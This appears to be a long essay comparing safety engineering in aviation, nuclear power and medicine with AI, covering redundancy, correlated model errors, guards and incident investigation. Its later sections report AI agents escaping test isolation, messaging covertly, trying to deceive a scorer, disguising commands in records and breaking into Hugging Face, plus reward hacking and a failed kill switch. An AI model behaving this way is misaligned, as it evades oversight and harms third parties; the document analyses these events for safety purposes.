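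A nuclear reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had back-up diesel generators to run its cooling pumps. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically and the generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the site. The operator had prepared for about six metres, and most of the generators were in basements.

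Only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators kept working. Two others, cooled by air instead of seawater, stayed dry, but the water had ruined the electrical equipment that connected them to the plant. The fuel in three reactors melted. The surviving generator powered the other two shut-down reactors that still contained fuel, and their fuel did not melt.

The ash and the tsunami both came from outside the system, but the tsunami exposed a worse design failure in one respect, because the event that made the back-up generators necessary was also likely to threaten them. The plant needed the generators most after a large earthquake, and large undersea earthquakes cause tsunamis.

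### Separation and diversity

Engineers make redundant parts less likely to fail together partly by keeping them apart. The DC-10 that crashed at Sioux City had three hydraulic systems, each with its own pumps and fluid, but pipes from all three ran through the tail, where fragments of the burst engine disc could reach them. It can be hard to say how much separation is enough. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, American and European regulators had identically worded rules about separating redundant wiring. The Europeans interpreted them more strictly, so Boeing had to redesign the wiring.

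Engineers can also make the parts different from one another, which they call diversity. An aircraft may measure its altitude by air pressure, by radar and by satellite, so that a blocked pressure sensor doesn't corrupt all three readings. Ariane 5's two navigation units lacked this protection because they ran the same software.

Parts with different designs may still have the same weakness. Downer points out that a 20-pound swan will strain any engine built to swallow four-pound birds, whoever designed it. Maintenance workers can also introduce the same fault into several parts. Investigators of a multiple engine failure on a Lockheed L-1011 found that the same staff had worked on all three engines and left the same oil seals off each one. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

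### Twenty-seven programs

Diversity seemed a promising remedy for software faults because identical copies of a program share the same faults. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. The system's reliability depends on how often the programs fail together.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a test in 1986 of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers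 with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed seven times in 10,000 tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their measured rates. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. Some students measured the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but more than one student checked for only one of these values. Programs whose mistakes seemed unrelated also failed together, because certain inputs were difficult in several ways.

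Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming too casual. N-version programming, as Avižienis (1990) describes it in *Software Fault Tolerance*, requires teams to follow strict rules about isolation and communication and to make their programs different. He and his colleagues had used such rules in an experiment with six programs, run after the one he criticised, and found few identical faults.

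In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the later experiment had counted faults in the code without reporting how often the programs failed together. Its 64-page specification also dictated much of the design, leaving the programmers less room to differ. They pointed out that all the university experiments had used students, and that their own programs were at least as reliable as those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. NASA researchers, including one of the critics, had meanwhile tested 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended. Their paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also reported that the failures were not independent.

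The NASA result is the strongest part of the reply because it makes careless methods an unlikely explanation for the joint failures. Neither experiment shows that diversity is useless. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average group of three programs failed four times in 100,000 tests, about 17 times less often than the average single program. If failures had been independent, the group would have failed about once in a million tests. The size of the benefit in other software is still uncertain. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a 2005 paper by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, a group that included another of the critics, still called the question debatable.

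### Guards

Bloomfield and Rushby similarly think that diversity in general probably makes a system much safer, but that nobody can say by how much in a particular case. When a result is easier to check than to produce, they suggest adding a guard, which is a simple, well-checked device that keeps a complex one within limits.

A reactor's protection system monitors only a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure, coolant flow and nuclear activity, and shuts the reactor down if any of them goes outside its limits. The physics of the core is complicated, but engineers can understand the protection system thoroughly even if they don't understand everything that might go wrong in the core.

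Suppose the ordinary controls let the reactor drift out of its limits once in ten years, and the guard fails to respond once in 1,000 demands. If the two failures are unrelated, they will happen together about once in 10,000 years. Nobody could run the whole plant long enough to confirm that figure, but testers may be able to confirm the guard's failure rate, as Littlewood and Wright showed for a similar target. The calculation again requires the failures to be independent, so the guard should have its own sensors and power supply. If the guard takes its readings from the system it checks, the same fault can make both fail.

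A guard also needs a safe action to take when it detects a problem. Swedish railways in Gothenburg used two separately written programs to control signals, and if the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. Stopping a train is usually safe, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. On the Airbus A310, when two programs controlling the flaps disagreed, the system disconnected itself and the pilots used procedures for landing without it.

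### When safeguards cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in technologies whose many parts can affect one another in unplanned ways, and where one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. A new safeguard may make matters worse because it adds parts, connections and warnings for the operators to understand. In one of his examples, designers had added metal plates to a reactor near Detroit as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece of this metal came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

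Even a simple spare can make a system less safe. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, where each engine has a one in ten chance of failing on a flight. One failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft, through an explosion or the loss of all power, is about 2.8%. With four engines it is about 3.9%, because the extra risk of an explosion outweighs the extra protection against losing power. Boeing used the same reasoning, with far smaller probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

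Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, took a more hopeful view. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which handled complex and dangerous work with few serious accidents. They attributed this safety record partly to constant training, to letting whoever noticed a danger act on it whatever their rank, and to overlapping duties, so people could catch each other's mistakes. They criticised managers who saw this overlap as waste.

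The political scientist Scott Sagan replied that people, unlike spare engines, may take less care when they know a colleague will check their work, and that managers who trust the safeguards may accept more risk elsewhere. He also found that false signals from safety devices and back-ups in the American missile-warning system had nearly set off nuclear wars.

The Berkeley studies are good evidence that organisation matters, and that adding people can help where adding equipment would not. They are weaker evidence against Perrow, since a few years with few accidents cannot show that a catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely. The crews in these studies also practised their dangerous work every day, whereas someone who watches an automatic system that almost never fails gets little practice and is likely to become bored.

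### Using one model to check another

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one, but language models have made the extra versions cheap. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are experimenting with the method again. Developers also use one AI model to check another's answers or actions. In both cases, the benefit depends on how often models make the same mistakes.

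*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It used two public leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if wrong answers were picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
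| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. A buyer who chooses the two best models may therefore not get two independent opinions.

The comparison with random picking exaggerates how alike the models are, because exam writers include wrong answers that look right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a fairer baseline, how often other models choose the same wrong answer to the same question. But whatever the reason two models agree on a wrong answer, a buyer can't count on the second to catch the first one's error.

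An invented example shows how large the problem could be. A checking model lets a wrong answer through if it would have given the same answer itself. Suppose it gets 10% of all questions wrong, but 50% of those the first model gets wrong, because the same questions are hard for both. If the two models choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, as on Helm, the checker passes 30% of the first model's errors. If its errors were unrelated to the first model's, it would pass about 3%, or about a tenth as many. The check is still worth having, since it catches 70% of the errors.

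Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used models as judges. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and the overestimate tended to be especially large for models from the judge's own company. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement that the models were related. A buyer who chose these two for diversity might have been as badly misled as the operators of the nuclear plant whose relay contained an unannounced chip.

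*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together. At the average of 0.77, and with errors of similar size, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same surprises, and the paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for them.

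*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on practical calculations and found a somewhat weaker resemblance among them. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, had a correlation of 0.65 in their patterns of answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 with most of the others. A developer could therefore benefit from measuring candidate pairs on its own task before choosing a checker. Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, so they would need to measure the current ones.

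Giving the checker different information may help more. The hospital's second model could receive the pharmacy's records and a drug database instead of the doctor's notes, much as an aircraft's radar altimeter measures height without relying on air pressure. A second copy of the same model with the same notes would offer the least protection, because it would probably repeat many of the first copy's mistakes and would contain any backdoor that somebody had planted in the weights.

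### Limiting what a model can do

A guard for an AI model can be ordinary software. If a model recommends doses of warfarin, a short program can compare each dose with the maximum for that patient and block anything higher. The program doesn't depend on how the model chose the dose, and programmers can test it as thoroughly as any other small program. It would not catch a dose that was within the limit but wrong for the patient.

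Other limits restrict the model's actions. A company can let a model read its customer records but not change them, cap the refunds it can issue in a day, or run it on a computer with no connection to the payment system. These limits hold whatever the model outputs, as long as the software that enforces them works and the model cannot alter it. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such guards or layered defences in the company and government safety frameworks they had examined, apart from one research proposal. The frameworks relied mainly on testing and adjusting the model.

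Limits work less well when a model's text can itself cause harm. No short program can tell whether a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous, so the developer has to use another model to check it, and the two models may make the same mistakes. Tight limits also make a model less useful. Blocking an assistant from sending emails prevents harmful ones, but it also removes a feature that customers may want.

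Many companies have a person approve each action the model proposes. This works best when requests are rare and the person can judge them independently. If an employee receives 200 proposals a day and 199 are right, they may soon approve everything without reading it. The company could instead let software handle routine requests within fixed limits and ask the employee only about irreversible actions, such as deleting records or sending money abroad.

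## Learning from service records and accidents

Engineers can build safeguards and backups only against failures they have thought of. They usually discover other failures once a component is in service, sometimes through a fatal accident. The sociologist John Downer thinks jetliners are safe mainly because the industry has learned from such discoveries, and much less because of its tests.

### The aviation paradox

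Regulators' predictions that a new jetliner's critical systems will fail less than once in a billion hours have mostly come true, even though tests and redundancy calculations are too limited to justify them. Airlines fly thousands of copies of a successful design, often for 20 hours a day, so after some years statisticians can compare the prediction with what happened. Downer cites a 1998 estimate that someone who took a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to have an even chance of dying in a crash, which works out to a risk of about one in ten million per flight.

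He explains the paradox by arguing that regulators really rely on how earlier aircraft of much the same design have performed, not on the tests and calculations in their paperwork. They satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm and assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable. Similarly, an army knows how often its rifles jam because it has used thousands of them.

This works under three conditions. The design must have a long service history. Manufacturers must practise design stability, which means changing the design so little that its history stays relevant. They must also study each failure and correct its cause, which Downer calls recursive practice, a term borrowed from the historian Edward Constant.

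The conditions depend on one another. Lessons from accidents tend to be narrow, such as how metal fatigues around one arrangement of rivets in damp, salty air, and a manufacturer that stops using that arrangement can no longer apply the lesson. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to delay even attractive inventions. Electronic flight controls and composite materials both promised to save weight and fuel, but airliner manufacturers waited until air forces had used them for decades. The first two conditions are enough to predict an aircraft's reliability, since a close copy of a mediocre aircraft will also be mediocre, but manufacturers need the third to make the aircraft more reliable.

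### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Concorde used little of what manufacturers had learned from earlier airliners, because flying at twice the speed of sound required a new wing, unusual landing gear, heat-resistant alloys and a higher cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003. In July 2000 one of them crashed after taking off from Paris, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. From this record, Downer calculates that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners, and he thinks regulators should have refused to approve it.

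Until that day, Concorde had never had a fatal accident. But by the rule of three, about 50,000 flights without one support only the claim that the crash rate is below one in 17,000. A single crash doesn't establish the rate either, because an airliner that crashes on average once in a million flights would still have about a 5% chance of at least one crash in 50,000. Concorde was probably less safe than other jets, but it made too few flights to tell by how much.

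The Concorde crash began when a tyre burst and a piece of it struck a fuel tank. French investigators counted 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated Concorde tyres, six of which had led to punctured tanks. These incidents were a warning, even from such a tiny fleet, but the modifications made before the crash had not removed the danger. Concorde is therefore an example of incomplete learning from earlier incidents as well as of a radical design.

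Downer also contrasts jetliners with nuclear reactors, of which about 400 were operating in 2011. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, they would have accumulated only a tenth of the hours needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. Reactors also differ from one another far more than jetliners do, because manufacturers use several basic designs and adapt each plant to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that the accidents had little relevance to other designs. Downer points out that, by the same reasoning, a clean record at one plant has little relevance to another. He cites estimates of one serious meltdown per 1,300 to 3,600 years of reactor operation, a much higher rate than official assessments predicted.

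France standardised its nuclear reactors, most of which belong to a few series of near-copies. When the operator found unexpected corrosion cracks at one plant in 2021, it knew which other reactors to examine, and it shut down about a dozen for checks or repairs. Standardisation made the discovery more useful, but it also allowed one flaw to affect a large part of the country's electricity supply.

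### How similar is similar enough?

Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi, who studied Boeing's 787, found that many aviation engineers saw its largely composite airframe as a radical innovation. Downer replies that this shows how conservative the engineers' idea of "radical" is. His reply is not fully convincing, because if the engineers' view doesn't count, he needs another way to measure how similar a new aircraft is to earlier ones. Otherwise he could call any new aircraft a modest or a radical development depending on whether it turned out to be safe.

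The 787's batteries are better evidence for his account. Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two did so in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours, and regulators grounded the planes. Large lithium-ion batteries had little history in airliners, and the calculation was wrong by a factor of at least 200.

The 737 MAX is a harder case for Downer's account. It was the latest version of an aircraft in service since 1968, yet two MAX jets crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The software involved was a small part of the aircraft. A regulator that relies on similarity to earlier aircraft still has to examine the differences, and for those it has only tests and analysis. Downer, writing before the crashes, acknowledged that even modest changes carry some uncertainty. His account explains why most new jetliners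 are safe, but it is less useful for identifying the exceptions in advance.

### What service revealed about the Comet and the 737

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers made dozens of modifications to deal with every cause they could think of. Flights resumed in March, and about two weeks later another Comet broke up. The accidents killed all 56 people on the two planes.

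Investigators then put a complete Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to simulate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, from a crack at the corner of a window. The two lost aircraft had made about 1,300 and 900 flights. De Havilland's own test section had survived more than 15,000 cycles, but engineers had earlier loaded it to about twice its normal pressure to prove its strength. This had slightly stretched the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue, so the section no longer represented the aircraft in service. According to Downer, airliners have oval windows today because of these accidents.

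The second case involved an old aircraft of a well-known type, a Boeing 737 flown by Aloha Airlines. On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot strip of its fuselage tore away at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands. One flight attendant died, and the pilots landed with the passengers exposed to the open air. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains why engineers had thought this impossible. They believed that cracks in the skin grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them, and that if inspectors missed one, metal straps would redirect it so that a small flap opened and let the air out gently.

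Salt water had seeped between the layers of metal and forced them apart. The rivets then carried loads meant for the glue, and small cracks formed at many rivet holes at once. When the cracks joined, the straps could not contain the tear. Boeing had tested a section of fuselage through 150,000 simulated flights, but that section was new and its glue was sound. The Aloha aircraft had made nearly 90,000 flights, mostly short ones in sea air. Millions of flights by younger 737s were little help in predicting the condition of one this old.

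The NTSB criticised Aloha's maintenance, and the airline replied that it had followed the FAA's rules. Downer calls the failure an "epistemic accident", in which engineers acted on beliefs that were reasonable but false. Both views have some support. Boeing and the FAA already knew about the faulty glue, and the FAA had ordered inspections of some joints the year before, but nobody expected the roof to come off in one piece. Afterwards the FAA and the manufacturers began a programme to look for similar damage in other ageing aircraft.

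### How lessons reach other people

A lesson is useful only if it reaches the people who operate the same component. In aviation, that depends largely on keeping investigation separate from punishment. Under international rules dating from 1951, accident investigators work to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The NTSB is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator, and American law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. The separation is incomplete, because the NTSB still names a probable cause and, as Downer notes, American accident reports conventionally apportion blame.

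Pilots and controllers can also report near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground, but United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the whole country. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. Because reporting is voluntary, analysts can use the reports to learn what goes wrong but not how often it happens.

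Companies that run nuclear plants must report significant events to the NRC, and their suppliers must report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. But somebody also has to recognise what a report means. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut off the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, so no harm followed. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same sequence could be serious at full power, but the company did not pass the warning on to other plants. In March 1979 much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island, and about half of the core melted.

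Drug regulators rely on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected side effects, and most are never reported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that the typical system missed about 94% of reactions. If a drug caused liver failure in 300 of three million patients, regulators might receive about 18 reports. That could be enough to alert them, because sudden liver failure is rare. They would have much more trouble noticing heart attacks like those that Vioxx caused, because heart attacks are common anyway.

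### When the next model is different

AI developers have plenty of usage to learn from, since a popular model can handle more requests in a day than the total number of flights made by every 737 ever built. But they are much less likely to keep the design stable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one capability index, found that the lead on this index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Customers don't have to switch models each time, but developers eventually retire the old versions.

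Experience with an old model could still be valuable when its successor behaves in much the same way, as sometimes happens. When OpenAI tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in real use, its purpose-built tests did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Some faults are also widespread. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, as present in all current leading language models, so a company that has found it in one model should expect it in the next.

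But the British institute's simulated hacking exercises are evidence against relying on a predecessor's service record. In those exercises, GPT-6 Astra often tried to plant malicious code in other people's software, though GPT-5.5 never had.

This mixture may arise because old habits persist while new abilities create new ways to fail. A model that can't break into a computer won't have done so, however long it has been in use. Experience is therefore probably a better guide to everyday mistakes than to dangerous actions that earlier models couldn't have carried out. Developers could make it a better guide by changing less at a time, but customers pay largely for greater ability. Aircraft manufacturers are also tempted to make bigger changes at once, and Downer thinks they resist because a reputation for unreliability can ruin them.

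### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents, copies of a model working with software tools, were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets.

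OpenAI had seen warnings. In May, an internal team noticed that agents in training had begun leaving one another notes in a shared store of software packages. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the tests, but they decided not to stop them. On 4 July the agents overloaded the store and it went offline. OpenAI removed the store, closed the security hole it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day the agents began using another route. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the notes. Restarting the tests was much like returning the Comet to service after engineers had fixed the causes they suspected, but before they knew what had happened.

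Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also got into other companies' environments.

Two reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one with help from the security company CrowdStrike. The other came from a joint investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the unusually broad access OpenAI gave them. They spent six days at its offices and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They received more than 70,000 of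 the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but it supplied computing worth about $400,000.

The terms were still very different from those of an air accident inquiry:

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report | An NTSB inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions | OpenAI | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | The NTSB |
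| What it covered | Events from May to July, their causes and OpenAI's response | The agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July | Anything relevant, including the regulator's conduct |
| Access to evidence | OpenAI's own records | Data that OpenAI agreed to supply | The NTSB can compel people to provide it |
| Control over publication | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove any information that was not public | The NTSB, within legal limits on confidential material |
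| What followed | OpenAI's own plan | No formal recommendations | Public recommendations, to which the FAA must reply |

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that nobody could complete as intended. These agents had worked out how to get the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's figures support this account of how the trouble began. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

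OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. If that is right, keeping the answers away from the agents would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

The two accounts of tampering are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the records its graders and monitors ultimately saw. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents successfully disguised commands in about 7% of the records they examined, though only in small experiments. Investigators of an AI incident may therefore have to check whether the agent altered its own records, which air crash investigators do not normally have to do with a flight recorder.

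The outside investigators also had far too much material to read, so they analysed it with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and that they can't rule out deliberate deception. They also acknowledge that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their wording, although they stand by their conclusions.

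Their biggest gap was that they did not examine the cause in training, which was outside their remit. OpenAI investigated this itself and found that cheating and probing of the computer environment had become more common in training runs behind the main model, and that the scoring had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. METR has proposed that independent investigators should trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

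In such an investigation, AI researchers could put the same model back into the same situation thousands of times, changing one thing at a time. Air accident investigators can't do this because they can't crash the same aircraft again. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do it with the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the attack.

After the break-in, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test computers and extended automatic monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. Staff are now expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is easier to design an alarm for an attack that has already happened. OpenAI also built a test of how often models attack computers outside their task, which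 it can run on each new model. The test is the nearest equivalent to a lesson that aircraft manufacturers carry from one design to the next.

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before resigning, thinks the company still fixes problems only after they appear. He cites a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

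### Who has to report an AI incident

California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, normally within 15 days. The definition mostly covers death, injury and a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. State officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

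The US federal government has so far relied mainly on demands and advice. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the response to one incident. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies later published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

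California's threshold would exclude most of the events aviation learns from. The United crew in 1974 hurt nobody, and neither did the agents that left notes for one another in May. A system modelled on NASA's would let a developer's staff report such events in confidence and share the lessons with competitors. Those lessons would probably be relevant to them, since Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents also set up improvised message boards.

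Several people have called for something closer to the aviation system. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named the FAA and the NTSB as models to copy, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). In October, 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a body to register and publicize major incidents. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign because he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering mistakes, not a threat to humanity's existence. He may be right, but accident investigators also found engineering mistakes in the Comet.

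## Approval and inspection by outsiders

Accident investigators start work after something has gone wrong, but other outsiders examine a product or company early enough to prevent harm. Medicine, aviation and nuclear power have four well-established ways of doing this.

| Arrangement | Who inspects | Who pays | What they may see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | FDA staff | Taxpayers, and drug companies through fees | Trial data, manufacturing details, the factory | Sale of the drug |
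| Aircraft certification | FAA staff, and manufacturers' employees acting for the FAA | Taxpayers, and the manufacturer for its own employees | Designs, analyses and test results | A new type entering service |
| Resident inspection of reactors | NRC staff based at the plant | Plant operators, through fees to the NRC | Almost anything on site | Nothing themselves, but the NRC can shut the plant |
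| Peer review by INPO, the nuclear industry's own institute | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | Plant operators, through membership dues | Almost anything on site | Nothing, but INPO can put pressure on the company's board |

### Two disasters behind drug approval

Until 1938, American companies could sell a new drug without showing anyone that it was safe. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting solvent that destroys the kidneys. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell of its "elixir sulfanilamide" but not its toxicity, and the product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. FDA staff traced the shipments and recovered most of the 240 gallons. They had the authority to do so only because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol,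 which it did not, and selling it as a "solution" would have been legal.

Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold new drugs. But if the FDA did not object in time, normally within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence was weak and repeatedly returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. She had read reports of nerve damage in British patients and asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug injured roughly 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had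 few cases, but Richardson-Merrell had already handed out about 2.5 million tablets through more than 1,000 doctors in what it called trials, for which it did not need the FDA's permission.

In October 1962 Congress closed both gaps. Companies now had to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people, and they could not sell it until the FDA had actively approved it. They also had to prove in controlled trials that it worked. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this law had more than halved the number of new drugs each year without doing much to keep out ineffective ones. Others replied that the decline had started before 1962. Requiring approval does harm patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug, and this harm is easy to overlook because those patients seldom know about it.

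Since 1992 drug companies have paid for part of the FDA's reviews, and the fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. Critics worry that relying on these fees makes the FDA too eager to please the companies. But a company owes the fee even if the FDA refuses the drug, and it cannot take its application to a more lenient American regulator.

### The 737 MAX

An airliner is too complicated for the FAA to check every detail of its design. Under delegated certification, some of the manufacturer's employees act on the FAA's behalf, for example by finding that a system complies with a particular rule. The manufacturer still pays them, and since 2009 Boeing has also selected and managed the ones who work for it. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it had about 1,500 of these employees, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw their work.

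Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient version of the Airbus A320. The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. In some steep manoeuvres they produced extra lift that tended to push the nose up, and the pilot's controls felt lighter than the rules allowed. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

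MCAS was originally designed to act only when two signs indicated a steep manoeuvre: a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and a strong g-force. It could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights revealed a similar problem at low speed, Boeing removed the g-force condition and increased the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight, so a single faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down repeatedly.

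Boeing classified a false activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic, which Boeing did not tell the FAA.

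The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change, but Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing it. Key FAA certification engineers, and the FAA staff who decide how much training pilots need, said they had been unaware of it. The FAA eventually delegated most of the roughly 90 certification plans to Boeing, including approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

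In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA's training staff to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They agreed, believing that it operated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. Later that year he found in a simulator that it also operated at low speed, and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator sessions. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training staff, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

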